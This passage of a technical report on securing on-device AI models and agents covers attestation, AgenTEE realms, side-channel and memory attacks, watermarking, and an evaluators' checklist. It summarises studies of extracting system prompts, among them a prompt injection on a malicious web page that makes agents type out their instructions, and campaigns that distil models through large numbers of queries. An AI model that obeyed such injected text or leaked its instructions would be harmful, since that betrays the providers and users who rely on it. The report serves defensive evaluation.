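If the phone maker runs the verifier, the provider has to trust the maker to reject its own faulty phones, even though that would disable a feature for the maker's customers. An independent company has less of a conflict of interest, but an attacker who broke into its verifier could obtain several providers' models. A provider with valuable weights should probably accept signed firmware lists from phone makers but make the final decision itself, so that it controls the release of the key. This resembles AgenTEE's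 arrangement, in which each owner checks its own realm. A small agent developer may not be able to keep up with the firmware of dozens of phone models, and would then have to pay someone else to do it.

Verification also affects the user's privacy. Bayerl and colleagues want to prevent anyone from tracking a user across sessions, but OMG's vendor has to find the right key each time an enclave starts, so the vendor can recognise the same installation. A provider that wants to revoke individual phones has the same problem. It could separate the key server from customer accounts, but it would still need an identifier for each phone.

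### ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant

On 1 December 2025, ByteDance launched an assistant that operates a phone for its user. It came on a prototype, the Nubia M153, which ByteDance developed with ZTE, according to Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2025). 心月 (2025) reported that a vice-president of Douyin, ByteDance's video app, responded to privacy concerns by pointing to a white paper on the product's website. Phala's *Doubao Phone* (2025) contains an English translation of the white paper, mixed with the translator's comments.

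The phone runs several models locally, including one that reads text in images and a larger one that interprets pictures and videos. In Phala's translation, ByteDance describes their protection as follows:

1. ByteDance encrypts the models with "platform keys" that are already inside the phone's TEE.
2. Before it sends or updates a model, it checks the phone's certificate to confirm that the hardware is secure.
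3. A service in the TEE decrypts the model. The phone then encrypts it again with hardware encryption and stores it in a dedicated folder.
4. When an app needs the model, the phone decrypts it and loads it into the inference framework while another service monitors the system's integrity. If the phone detects an attempt to gain high privileges, it refuses to decrypt or load the model.

Re-encryption on the phone keeps distribution cheap because every phone can download the same file, and each phone can still store it under its own key if the hardware encryption is specific to the device. But ByteDance doesn't explain whether the platform keys differ between phones. If all phones of one type share a key, a thief who extracts it from one phone could open every model file that ByteDance encrypts with it, including later versions.

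The white paper also does not specify where inference happens. Phala comments that the phone runs as much sensitive inference as possible in the TEE, but ByteDance's own description places only the keys and the decryption service there. If the inference framework runs in ordinary Android, the kernel can read the weights in memory. Protection then depends on detecting the attacker before the model loads and on nobody compromising the kernel afterwards. TZ-LLM, by contrast, keeps the weights hidden even if nobody detects the attack.

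The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-backed research institute, later rated the assistant L5 on a scale from L1 to L5. IT之家's *豆包手机助手通过泰尔实验室首批端云协同机密计算能力评测* (2026) lists 15 test areas, including the phone's root of trust, its TEE and remote attestation. The consumer version appeared the same day, 14 September 2026, for the Nubia NaviX Ultra. The test concerned how the phone and the cloud protect users' information. It is useful evidence that the assistant has the components for attestation, but it doesn't show that a phone's owner can't copy the weights.

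### When a genuine report misleads the provider

In a relay attack, the attacker obtains a real report from a protected environment and presents it over a connection they control. The signature and fingerprint are correct, so the provider sends the model to the attacker. OMG's report contains the enclave's public key, which lets the vendor encrypt the model so only that enclave can decrypt it. An AgenTEE realm needs a similar link between its attestation token and its TLS connection. This link does not prove whose phone the realm is on. An attacker could direct the request to a different, uncompromised phone. The weights would stay protected there, but the provider might assign the licence to the wrong customer.

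A stolen attestation key is more serious. An attacker can use it to sign a report for an unprotected program, containing any fingerprint and public key the provider expects. The attacker might get the key through a flaw in the TEE or by opening a phone. The provider may notice requests from several places under one phone's identity, and can then revoke that identity. But the thief needs only one successful request to get the current model, so revocation protects only later versions. If the manufacturer has given a batch of phones the same attestation key, revoking it also cuts off every honest owner in the batch.

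A program with a known security bug can also pass attestation. Suppose the first public image has a bug that lets an attacker read the engine's memory by sending a malformed prompt. The provider fixes the bug in the second image but leaves the first one's fingerprint on its list. An attacker can then start the old image, pass attestation, receive the newest weights and use the bug to copy them. The provider therefore has to remove the old fingerprint once enough phones have updated, or sooner if the bug is serious, even though this disables the model for customers who haven't installed the update.

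Removing the fingerprint doesn't help with phones that already hold a sealed copy. ByteDance's white paper sets a 96-hour limit for repairing critical services, but an attacker can disconnect a phone before the repair arrives. The old image can still unseal its old model, so the attacker can exploit the bug until the licence expires, or indefinitely if the bug also lets them skip the licence check.

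## Connecting a model, an agent and applications that distrust one another

After the owners have delivered their assets, their programs have to exchange data. The agent sends prompts to the model and calls to the applications, and each message gives its recipient another party's data. AgenTEE, the design by Abdollahi and colleagues, keeps these exchanges away from Android and limits what each company's program can read.

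### Why one protected environment is not enough

If a model provider, an agent provider and a travel company put all their programs in one realm, Android could not read them. But the realm would run its own Linux kernel, which could read every program inside it, just as Android's kernel can read every app. Whoever supplied that kernel, or exploited a bug in it, could copy the weights, the system prompt and the travel company's passwords.

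Attestation would also be awkward because the realm's fingerprint covers its whole starting image. An update from one company would change the fingerprint that the other two check, so all three would have to agree on every new image.

Software can separate the parts of an agent without special hardware. In the AgenTEE paper, Abdollahi and colleagues cite IsolateGPT, a 2024 research system, as an example of designs that use the operating system to run components in separate processes and filter the requests each process can make to the kernel. They consider this adequate for a simple agent, such as one that fetches public news. This separation can stop a malicious tool from reading another tool's data, but it hides nothing from the kernel, which enforces it.

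AgenTEE therefore puts the agent, the inference engine and each third-party application in a realm of its own.

### How two realms share memory

The Realm Management Monitor (RMM) normally lets only one realm use each page of protected memory. Two realms can therefore exchange data only through normal memory, which the hypervisor can read, so they have to encrypt every message. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2025), in *CAEC*, changed the RMM so that realms can share pages that the hypervisor and all other realms cannot read. AgenTEE uses this system. An agent realm and a model realm would connect as follows:

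1. The agent realm asks the RMM to make part of its memory shareable. The hypervisor supplies the physical pages but cannot read them afterwards.
2. The agent provider checks the model realm's attestation report, and the model provider checks the agent realm's. Each report includes an identifier that the RMM gave the realm when it started. Each company sends the identifier it has checked to its own realm.
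3. The agent realm gives the RMM the model realm's identifier and specifies whether that realm may write to the shared memory or only read it.
4. The model realm reserves an address range of the same size for sharing with the agent realm.
5. The model realm asks for access. The RMM checks that both realms have agreed, then adds the pages to the model realm's tables.

The agent realm can withdraw access later, and the model realm cannot pass it on to a third realm.

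The identifiers prevent the hypervisor from replacing the genuine model realm with a malicious one after the check. The hypervisor controls where each realm's memory goes, so if realms identified one another by memory address, it could shut down the genuine realm and start a malicious one at the same address. The RMM gives every new realm a fresh identifier, so the malicious realm's identifier would not match.

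The companies also have to repeat the check after every restart, because the identifiers change. Even if a realm could unseal its assets offline, it would still need a network connection to learn its partner's new identifier. The CAEC paper suggests that realms might attest directly to one another, but leaves this to future work.

Shared memory lets a malicious program change a message while the recipient is using it. For example, an agent could write a harmless request, wait for a booking application to approve it, and then replace the hotel's price. To prevent this, the application should copy each message into private memory before checking it. CAEC leaves such precautions to the programs in the realms. AgenTEE adds a 184-line Python module that divides the shared memory into message channels.

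A phone maker would have to adopt CAEC's modified RMM. CAEC adds 1,825 lines of code to the RMM's existing 29,000 or so (6%), and every realm on the device would depend on the extra code. Arm plans a related feature called planes, which divides one realm into compartments that can share memory. But all the compartments have to trust the software that manages them, so rival companies would need to agree on who supplies it.

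### When shared memory saves time or space

On a development board, realms that used CAEC needed up to 209 times fewer processor cycles to exchange messages than realms that encrypted them with OpenSSL. Exchanging unencrypted messages through normal memory was just as fast as using CAEC, so CAEC's advantage came from avoiding encryption.

That saving hardly matters for prompts. The phone agent T3A's 11,400-token prompts contain roughly 46 KB of text, which TZ-LLM's board could decrypt in about five microseconds if it worked as fast as it does on weights. Even at a hundredth of that speed, the user wouldn't notice the delay.

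Sharing a whole model saves much more memory. Three realms that each held a copy of Llama-3.2-3B needed 7.8 GB in total, while three that shared one copy needed 4.33 GB. Inference with GPT-2 took 13.4 seconds on average whether the model was in private or shared memory. However, a realm that can read the weights can also copy them, so a provider could share a secret model this way among its own realms but not with a rival's. Companies that distrust one another would be safer keeping the weights in one realm that answers prompts from the others.

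### One itinerary request

One of AgenTEE's two test agents plans trips. It takes a destination, length, budget, interests and other requirements, and prompts the model for a daily schedule with costs. Suppose a user wants four days in Lisbon for €800 with a wheelchair-accessible hotel, and a travel company runs a booking application in a third realm.

The user types the request into an ordinary Android app, which forwards it to the agent realm. The agent code adds its system prompt and writes the result into the memory it shares with the model realm. The model produces a plan. The agent code turns the hotel part of the plan into a search and sends it to the booking realm through a different shared region. It then puts the hotels from the search into another prompt, receives the finished plan and returns it to the app for display.

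| Software | What it can read | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Android and the user's app | The request and the finished plan | The system prompt, the weights and all messages between realms |
| Agent realm | The request, the model's answers and the hotel results | The weights, the KV cache and the travel company's passwords |
| Model realm | The system prompt, the request and the hotel results | The rest of the agent code and the travel company's passwords |
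| Booking realm | The city, dates, price limit and need for wheelchair access | The system prompt, the weights and the rest of the trip |

An attacker who controls Android's kernel can read the first row without breaking into any realm, a case that AgenTEE's threat model excludes. Preventing this would require a way to send input from the touch screen to the agent realm, and output from the realm to the display, without the kernel being able to read either.

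The companies behind the software in the table may learn more than the table shows. For example, the engine could forward prompts to the model provider over the encrypted connection that delivered the weights, unless the agent provider has checked the engine's code or that connection closes after delivery.

### What AgenTEE's test measured

Abdollahi and colleagues ran the trip planner and a chatbot on a Radxa Rock 5B board with two small models. They compared AgenTEE with two weaker arrangements, one that ran the agent and the engine as ordinary processes and one that ran them in ordinary virtual machines. The table gives the median total time over nine queries.

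| Agent and model | Ordinary processes | Ordinary virtual machines | AgenTEE | AgenTEE's extra time over processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT2-Medium | 93.45 s | 96.29 s | 98.25 s | 5.14% |
| Chatbot, Llama-3.2-1B | 277.80 s | 284.90 s | 289.55 s | 4.23% |
| Trip planner, GPT2-Medium | 163.82 s | 168.99 s | 170.77 s | 4.24% |
| Trip planner, Llama-3.2-1B | 462.31 s | 473.26 s | 485.18 s | 4.95% |

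The AgenTEE paper gives the last overhead as 4.08%, but the times it reports imply 4.95%. Both figures are consistent with its main claim that the total overhead stayed below 5.15%.

In one test, which ran the chatbot with GPT2-Medium, the overhead for inference alone was higher. Inference took 92.16 seconds in an ordinary process and 98.22 seconds in AgenTEE, or 6.57% longer. The total overhead was lower because the ordinary process spent another 1.29 seconds outside inference, while AgenTEE spent 0.03. The paper doesn't explain why the time outside inference differed. Without that difference, the total overhead would also have been about 6.6%.

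Using virtual machines at all accounted for most of the extra time in three of the four tests and about half in the fourth. Moving from ordinary virtual machines to realms added only 1.05 to 2.52%, so a phone maker that already runs its model in a virtual machine should see little slowdown from switching.

The comparison is useful for judging relative overhead, but the board had no accelerator support for realms, so answers took between 98 and 485 seconds. The percentages could be different on a faster phone. In the slowest test, AgenTEE's median total time was 3.93 seconds longer than its median inference time. If that gap is a real delay, it would add less than 1% to an eight-minute answer but almost 40% to a ten-second one.

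OpenCCA, the prototype that ran on the board, lacks the hardware checks that protect real realms, so the test measured speed but could not show whether the isolation holds. The test also used only two realms, one for the agent and one for the engine, with none for an application. The overhead of tool calls, and of running many realms on a phone with limited memory, is therefore still unknown.

### Putting several agents in one virtual machine

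Giving every program its own virtual machine can slow startup and limit how many programs can run. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) found that a confidential virtual machine for one agent took about 18 seconds to start on a server. The AMD technology they used also limits a server to about 500 of these machines.

The Omega system puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine and separates them with processor privilege levels. A small monitor runs at the highest level, the software that manages the agents runs below it, and the agents and model service run at the lowest. Each agent has its own sandbox. Agents exchange data through shared memory, which reduced delays by more than a factor of ten compared with separate virtual machines. Omega also uses a server graphics processor with its own protected memory, which phones lack.

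Everyone has to trust Omega's monitor and management software. In AgenTEE, the companies need to trust only the device's hardware and firmware, but the design uses more memory. Each realm in the CAEC tests had a 43 MB kernel and a 233 MB file system. If five application realms each kept all of this in memory, they would take up about 1.4 GB, more than a tenth of a 12 GB phone's memory. A phone maker could compromise by giving the model and the agent separate realms and grouping small applications under one trusted manager.

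### Prompts that leave through answers

AgenTEE stops Android from reading the system prompt in memory. But the model receives that prompt as input and writes answers for the user, so the user can still ask the model to reveal it.

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries different ways of asking models for their hidden prompts and favours those that work. Of 41 commercial models, 33 described their instructions after a single request, and the other eight did so after longer conversations. The paper counts all 41 as successes, meaning only that repeated attempts produced similar text. One model gave its prompt word for word. For 68% of the models, the agent got little beyond their identity and general principles, which might have come from training rather than a hidden prompt.

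Assistants with published prompts provide better evidence. Zheng and colleagues scored how closely the recovered text matched the real prompt in meaning, with 1 for a perfect match. The recovered text scored 0.872 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.671 for OpenAI's Codex CLI, both coding assistants.

Telling a model to keep its prompt secret barely helped, lowering the average score from 0.719 to 0.676 in a test of four models with known prompts. Adding a detailed description of the attacks lowered it to 0.587. A filter that blocks answers containing long passages of the prompt would stop exact copies, but most of the recovered prompts were paraphrases.

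Similarity scores can also mislead. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a sentence with the opposite meaning scores higher for word overlap than a correct summary. They therefore also counted how many of a prompt's key terms, such as tool names and limits, an attacker recovered.

### Actions that reveal the agent's rules

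Hiding the model's raw answers does not fully protect the prompt. Li and colleagues attacked six agents that operate phones, browsers or computers, all using the older model GPT-4o. Text on a malicious web page caused the agents to type their instructions into the page. The attack recovered 77% of the key terms from one phone agent, MobileAgent, but only 4% from the browser agent SeeAct, whose prompt has very long tool descriptions. The average was about 32%. A realm would not stop this attack, because the agent is allowed to type into web pages.

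An instruction not to reveal the prompt worked better in this study, cutting the share of key terms recovered in a chatbot test from 49.9% to 14.6%. But the researchers had not adapted their attack to the defence, so a determined attacker might recover more.

A stolen prompt can help with further attacks. When Li and colleagues added recovered prompts to a prompt injection against the chatbot, its success rate rose from 13.33% to 76.67%. The prompts probably account for only part of the increase, because the researchers also changed the wording of the injection. Adding the output of another extraction method raised the success rate to 40.67%, even though that method recovered almost none of the key terms.

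An application can learn some of an agent's rules from the tool calls it receives, without using any trick. The travel company in the Lisbon example could submit its own requests with different budgets and see which price limits reached its booking realm. If the limit was always 40% of the budget, the company would have learned the agent's rule. An agent provider can make this harder by sending each application as little information as possible, but the application needs enough to do its job.

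A provider should assume that a determined user can learn much of the system prompt. It should never put passwords there, and it should enforce spending limits in ordinary code that checks each tool call, so that the limits still work after someone has read them.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

A customer can also train an imitation of a model on the model's answers, a process called distillation. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces such attacks to 2016, when researchers copied simple models through their public interfaces. In 2024, researchers used queries to recover some of the weights of commercial language models.

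*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods of copying a model. Each method trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the answers a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave to 1,000 questions. The copies' average scores on six tests ranged from 55.8% to 61.1%. Training directly on the answers did almost exactly as well as the best method. The smaller model could already follow instructions, so much of its score probably came from its earlier training.

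When the number of questions rose from 100 to 10,000, accuracy stayed about the same with direct training and fell with two other methods. A few thousand answers may therefore add little general ability to an already capable model, although they could still teach it a narrow skill.

Real campaigns are far larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese laboratories that had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI warned in a joint advisory that such campaigns had extracted billions of tokens from American models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published the same month, describes operators who got its models to reproduce reasoning that OpenAI keeps out of their final answers. The operators did this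 through conversation alone, without breaking any encryption.

A single phone generates training data slowly. At the 17.9 tokens per second that Dong and Jiang measured, it would take less than five hours to produce 1,000 answers of 300 tokens, but about eight and a half years to produce 16 million. A hundred phones could produce 16 million in about a month. For a small phone model, the thief might need far fewer answers.

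Cloud providers can look for suspicious accounts and block them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods reduced the data taken from Claude by about 90 to 99%. The provider of an offline model doesn't see the queries. The model's realm could limit the number of answers per day if it has a counter that the owner cannot reset, but a low limit would also affect heavy users.

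Attempts to copy a model through its answers are difficult to detect from the questions asked. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, two of three detectors recognised a method that generates its own follow-up questions. When an attacker used questions from a fixed collection, the detectors mostly failed to distinguish them from normal use. Defences that alter the answers worked against some copying methods but had little effect on others.

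Copies can also be less safe than the original. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes a copy of a medical model that lost safety behaviour even though the copying used only harmless questions.

### What the user can check

A realm that hides agent code from thieves also hides it from the phone's owner and from independent researchers. The user in the Lisbon example might want to know whether the agent favours hotels that pay a commission, or whether it sends each request to its provider. Security software on Android could detect that the agent realm was sending data, but couldn't read the data.

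If the provider publishes the source code and build instructions for its realm's public image, anyone can rebuild the image and compare its fingerprint with the one in the attestation report. That fingerprint doesn't cover the secret agent code, which arrives later. The public software could compute a fingerprint of the secret code as it arrives and add it to the report. A user could then confirm that their phone runs the same agent code as everyone else's, without learning what the code does.

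An independent auditor could read the secret code and publish the fingerprints of the versions it approves. The user would have to trust the auditor, and every update would need a new review, even if it changed only one sentence of the system prompt. The auditor would also have to test the agent with the particular model it uses, because the code alone doesn't determine what the agent will do. Forough and colleagues found no widely established framework that combines the necessary protections for agents in commercial use.

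Omega lets users set limits on an agent without reading its code. A user submits a policy with each task, and software outside the agent checks every tool call against it. The user receives the result and a log of the agent's actions, which Omega protects against later changes. In the Lisbon example, a policy could stop the agent from spending more than €800 or contacting an unknown server, but these checks could not easily detect that the agent had ranked a worse hotel first.

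Asking the agent about itself is unreliable. Of the 41 models that Zheng and colleagues questioned, 11 named the wrong company as their developer.

A provider could divide the agent in two, publishing the code that controls payments, permissions and network connections and keeping only the prompts and planning logic secret. Outsiders could then check what the agent can do with the user's money and data, though they couldn't see why it recommends one hotel over another.

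## Testing the protection and preparing for its failure

TZ-LLM, FlexServe and AgenTEE all trust the firmware beneath them and exclude side channels and physical attacks from their threat models. A provider that adopts one of these designs still faces those attacks, so it has to test for them separately and decide in advance what to do if someone steals the model.

### Flaws in firmware and trusted applications

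Protected code often fails where it accepts requests from outside. A trusted application takes requests from Android, which an attacker may control. If the application uses a length or an address from a request without checking it, the attacker may be able to make it reveal or overwrite memory that Android cannot access.

The damage depends on which program has the flaw. A flaw in the inference engine exposes the model directly. A flaw in another company's trusted application endangers the model only if the secure-world operating system also fails. A flaw in the EL3 firmware is the worst, because that firmware controls memory isolation for both TrustZone and CCA.

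An evaluator should also test how protected programs handle false replies from the kernel, which Wang and colleagues call Iago attacks.

In 2022, researchers at Tel Aviv University showed a flaw in the trusted application that stores keys on Samsung phones. An attacker who controlled Android could make the application reuse a value that its encryption must never repeat, which exposed keys that were supposed to stay in the secure world. Some newer phones used a safer format, but the attacker could request the old one. If a phone sealed model weights with such a key, the attacker could decrypt the file without attacking the inference engine.

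### Memory that a shared accelerator does not clear

A graphics processor has a small, fast on-chip memory for numbers that a program needs repeatedly. If the chip doesn't clear this memory when it switches programs, the next program can read what the last one left there. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), an advisory from the security company Trail of Bits, reports this flaw in chips from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD, and Google confirmed it in some chips from Imagination. An attacker needs only a program that can use the graphics processor, which usually requires no special privileges.

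In the demonstration, a 7-billion-parameter model ran on an AMD desktop card while a second program collected about 181 MB of leftover data per question. About 80 MB of weights leaked in one pass through the model, which is far too little to copy it but enough to recognise a public model. The attacker could then download the same model, capture the 4 KB input to the running model's last layer, and calculate each word of the answer. The researchers had replaced one of the engine's calculation routines with their own, so an unmodified engine might leak differently.

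A secret model would resist this form of eavesdropping better, because the attacker could not download the weights missing from the capture. The leaked fragments would still be real weights, though, so a provider should check whether repeated captures reveal more of the model.

The fixes vary by manufacturer. In January 2024, Apple said its A17 and M3 chips contained fixes, but Trail of Bits found that an M2 MacBook Air was still vulnerable. Qualcomm had by then patched some devices through firmware. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, a bulletin last revised in July 2025, describes a mode that stops programs from running in parallel on the graphics processor and clears the processor's registers between programs. An administrator has to turn this mode on, and AMD expects it to reduce performance. A provider therefore can't assume that a device with the latest driver is protected.

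A TEE does not automatically protect data left inside the accelerator, because TrustZone's address controller and pKVM's page tables restrict access to DRAM. ASGARD resets the NPU before another user gets it. A design that switches the NPU between worlds for each job needs a way to clear it that is equally reliable and also fast.

### What caches reveal

Programs on the same processor also share its caches, which hold recently used data. A program can sometimes time its own memory accesses to work out what another program has read. The *SoK* survey by Huang and colleagues describes DeepCache, an attack that used such timings to recover the structure of compiled models.

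Caches can also reveal text, because a language model begins by looking up each token in a table, and the location it reads depends on the token. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that monitored these lookups and recovered up to 40% of English text.

Timing reveals which memory locations a program reads, but not the values stored there, so a model that reads its weights in a fixed order leaks little about them this way.

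### Power and electromagnetic measurements

A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions change with the data it processes. Memory isolation doesn't prevent this, because the calculation itself causes these changes. Published attacks vary widely in what they recover from these signals, and a model's architecture is much easier to recover than its weights.

*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) attacked Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for running models on devices. The method compared an unknown model's emissions with those of layers the researchers had built themselves, one layer at a time. It identified each layer's type, size and other settings with 99.91% accuracy on image models such as MobileNet V3 and ResNet-50, but recovered no weights. A thief would learn little from this about a language model built on a published design such as Llama. If the architecture were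 new, the provider would lose a trade secret, and the thief would have a starting point for an attack on the weights.

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from the graphics processors of two small Nvidia computers. They guessed a weight, predicted how the chip's emissions would vary with known inputs if the guess were right, and compared the prediction with measurements. With enough measurements, the correct guess matches best. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, the attack on the older computer took about 15 million measurements over ten days.

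The attack recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image model on one computer, and 316 from the first layer on the other. Horvath and colleagues could not afford to extract a full model, though they thought a well-funded company or government could. Once the measurements were ready, each 8-bit weight took about five minutes to calculate. At that rate, calculating the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters would take one computer about 76,000 years, or ten thousand computers more than seven years. Deeper layers are harder to extract because each measurement there depends on four 8-bit weights at once.

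In *Kraken*, a later paper, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network by attacking tensor cores, the specialised circuits that most large models use. They needed at most hundreds of thousands of measurements per weight, where BarraCUDA had needed millions. They also found that a desktop graphics card running Llama 3.2 1B gave off emissions that depended on the model's weights. The card's emissions were detectable from a metre away, through glass.

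*Kraken* also points out that a thief who wants a fine-tuned public model may need only its adapter. Extracting an adapter with 5 million weights would take a thousand computers about 17 days at BarraCUDA's rate, if that rate held for a language model. The confidential adapters that Ozkan and Jeong propose leave less to protect inside a TEE, but the smaller secret is also closer to a size that a laboratory could extract.

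User data is an easier target than weights. Alhalawani and colleagues measured emissions from a Raspberry Pi 5 running Llama-3.2-1B. With 97.2% accuracy, they identified which of 50 sensitive words, such as names of illnesses, the model had just generated. They also reconstructed the model's internal state just before it chose a word. For words absent from the training measurements, the correct token was among the top 100 of 128,256 candidates in 67% of cases. From the same state, they recovered the general meaning of the prompt. An agent's system prompt is part of the model's input, so its meaning might leak too.

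The test used short, fixed replies and a processor locked at one speed, so a busy phone would be harder to measure. Predicting words from the whole vocabulary also relied on the model's public output weights, which would not be available for a secret model.

| Attack | Hardware | What it recovered | What it did not recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftoverLocals | AMD desktop graphics card | Fragments of weights, and a public model's answers | A complete set of weights |
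| TPUXtract | Google Edge TPU | Architecture | Weights |
| BarraCUDA | Two Nvidia edge computers | Up to 9,564 parameters from the first layers | The rest of the model |
| Kraken, at close range | Nvidia edge computer | All 288 weights of one layer | A large model |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5 | Generated words and the prompt's general meaning | Weights |

Chip makers can add shielding or electrical noise. Software can shuffle the order of multiplications, or mask the data with random values so that emissions no longer depend on it directly. Masking slows the calculation, which matters on a phone that already generates text slowly. Nvidia responded to BarraCUDA by advising users to prevent physical access, which doesn't help a model provider when the attacker owns the phone.

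### Reading the memory chips

TrustZone blocks unauthorised memory access but does not require the chip to encrypt the memory's contents. For this reason, TZ-LLM excludes physical attacks on memory from its threat model. On a phone without memory encryption, the weights travel between the memory chips and the processor in plaintext. If a model uses all its weights for every token, they all cross that connection each time, so a complete recording of one token's traffic would contain the entire model.

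Software can encrypt the weights itself. GuardiaNN, a TrustZone design in the *SoK* survey, keeps the model encrypted in DRAM and decrypts it only inside the chip. This could work for a small model. With an 8 GB language model, the processor would have to decrypt all 8 GB for every token. That takes TZ-LLM's board 0.9 seconds, so it could generate only about one token per second. Large models therefore need encryption built into the memory hardware.

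Encrypted memory can fail too. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, published in October 2025, describes an attack on servers with DDR5, a current type of memory. The researchers placed a recording device between the memory and the processor. The device cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The servers' encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values and use them to work out secrets.

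The attack extracted keys from Intel and AMD TEEs, including attestation keys from fully updated machines. With those keys, the researchers could pass Nvidia's attestation checks while running AI workloads without a TEE. A provider that relied on those checks would have sent its model to an unprotected machine. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no fix, because physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection.

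The recording device can't be used on phones in the same way. A server's memory usually plugs into a socket, where the device can be inserted, but a phone's memory is soldered to the board or stacked on the processor. An attacker would have to remove the memory, add connections and reattach it without breaking the phone or disturbing very fast signals. This takes better equipment and more skill than attacking a server, but the attacker can practise on spare phones and needs to succeed only once. If the phone's memory is unencrypted, the attacker can also skip the hardest part of TEE.fail, working out secrets from ciphertext.

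The lesson about encryption does carry over. Even if a phone encrypts its memory, a provider should ask whether repeated data produces repeated ciphertext.

### Disturbing the startup code

In a fault attack, the attacker disturbs the chip during its startup checks with a voltage change or an electromagnetic pulse, so that the chip skips a check or makes a mistake. The attacker may then be able to run their own firmware at the highest privilege level.

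In December 2025, the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger reported that its researchers had used timed electromagnetic pulses to take full control of a phone chip, MediaTek's Dimensity 7300, during startup. A software update cannot replace the chip's initial startup code because that code is fixed in the chip.

Such an attack undermines both TrustZone and pKVM, because they depend on uncompromised firmware at EL3. It could also undermine attestation if the attacker's firmware can use the attestation key or falsify the measurements. The attack requires physical access, so it is of little use to remote malware, but a device owner with laboratory tools can repeat it until it works.

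### A checklist for evaluators

An evaluator should test the exact phone model and firmware that the provider plans to support. A result from a development board doesn't show that a phone clears its NPU or encrypts its memory.

| Class of attack | What to test | What failure looks like | What the vendor should supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in firmware and trusted applications | Send malformed and out-of-order requests to protected programs; try to install an older signed version | A crash, a reply containing private memory, or an old version that can still open current assets | An independent code review, a list of past flaws with the dates of their fixes, and a promised support period |
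| Leaks through shared hardware | Leave known marker values in the accelerator and look for them from an ordinary app; compare cache timings for different prompts | A marker survives the switch, or timings distinguish the prompts | The clearing procedure for each chip and driver, and confirmation that it is on by default |
| Power and electromagnetic leaks | Compare measurements with fixed and varying weights, then with fixed and varying prompts | A statistical difference that appears again in new measurements | The equipment and number of measurements used, and proof that the test covered the NPU |
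| Attacks on memory and startup code | Have a laboratory inspect memory traffic, restore old memory contents and disturb the startup checks | Plaintext or repeating ciphertext, accepted old data, or unsigned code that starts | The encryption method, any protection against restored data, and the physical attacks that the certificate covers |

Forough and colleagues expect attestation to cover a device's patch level, which the provider can compare with the vendor's list of fixes before sending any assets.

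The usual test for electromagnetic leaks is test vector leakage assessment (TVLA). To test for weight leaks, the evaluator records one group of measurements with a fixed weight and another with random weights, then calculates a score at each moment of the recording:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

The numerator is the difference between the two groups' average signals. The denominator adjusts for how much each group varies (*s*) and how many measurements it contains (*n*). A score above 4.5 or below −4.5 conventionally counts as a leak.

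Neither result is conclusive. A high score shows that the emissions depend on the weight, but an attacker may still be unable to recover it. Long recordings also produce some high scores by chance. Alhalawani and colleagues recorded about 11.25 million points per measurement, and if the points were independent, about 76 of them would cross the threshold even without a leak. The evaluator should therefore repeat the test and check whether the same points cross the threshold again. A low score shows only that the test found no leak with the number of measurements taken. A test with 10,000 measurements is therefore weak evidence of protection against an attack like BarraCUDA, which used millions.

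A firmware or driver update could easily turn off a clearing step, but the software tests are cheap enough to run after every update. A provider could share the cost of the laboratory tests with others that use the same chip.

### Watermarks and THEMIS

A provider can't take back copied weights, but it can prepare to prove ownership by adding a watermark, a hidden feature of the model that it can later recognise. One common method is to train the model to give an unusual answer to secret trigger inputs. If a suspect app gives the same answers, the provider has evidence that the app contains its model, even if the app encrypts its files.

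Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, built a tool that lets an app store add watermarks to apps developers have already submitted. Models in mobile formats are read-only and do not support training, so THEMIS works in four steps:

1. It takes the model out of the app, copying it from memory if the file is encrypted.
2. It rebuilds the model in a form that it can edit.
3. It calculates new values for selected weights, without training, so that the trigger inputs produce the chosen answers.
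4. It puts the marked model back into the app.

THEMIS watermarked the models in 327 of 403 apps from Google Play (81.14%). Most of its design effort went into working without the developer's training data. When a model's list of labels is also missing, THEMIS has to generate suitable examples, and accuracy can fall by up to 12.76%, according to the *SoK* survey. A loss that large would be unacceptable in a medical app. A provider with its own training data should do better by adding the watermark before release and measuring its effect on accuracy.

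The survey attributes the 19% failure rate to protections against repackaging and to unfamiliar decryption functions. THEMIS has to extract a model before it can watermark it, so it works worst on the apps best protected against extraction. A model that runs entirely inside a TEE would need to be watermarked before delivery.

According to the survey, a watermark may stop working after someone converts the model to another format or adds code that changes its inputs or outputs, even if the model's ordinary answers remain good. A thief could also add a second watermark and claim ownership. Huang and colleagues expect the original mark to survive this. The real owner could then show an earlier copy that has only the first mark, provided that the owner kept a dated record of the model and its triggers.

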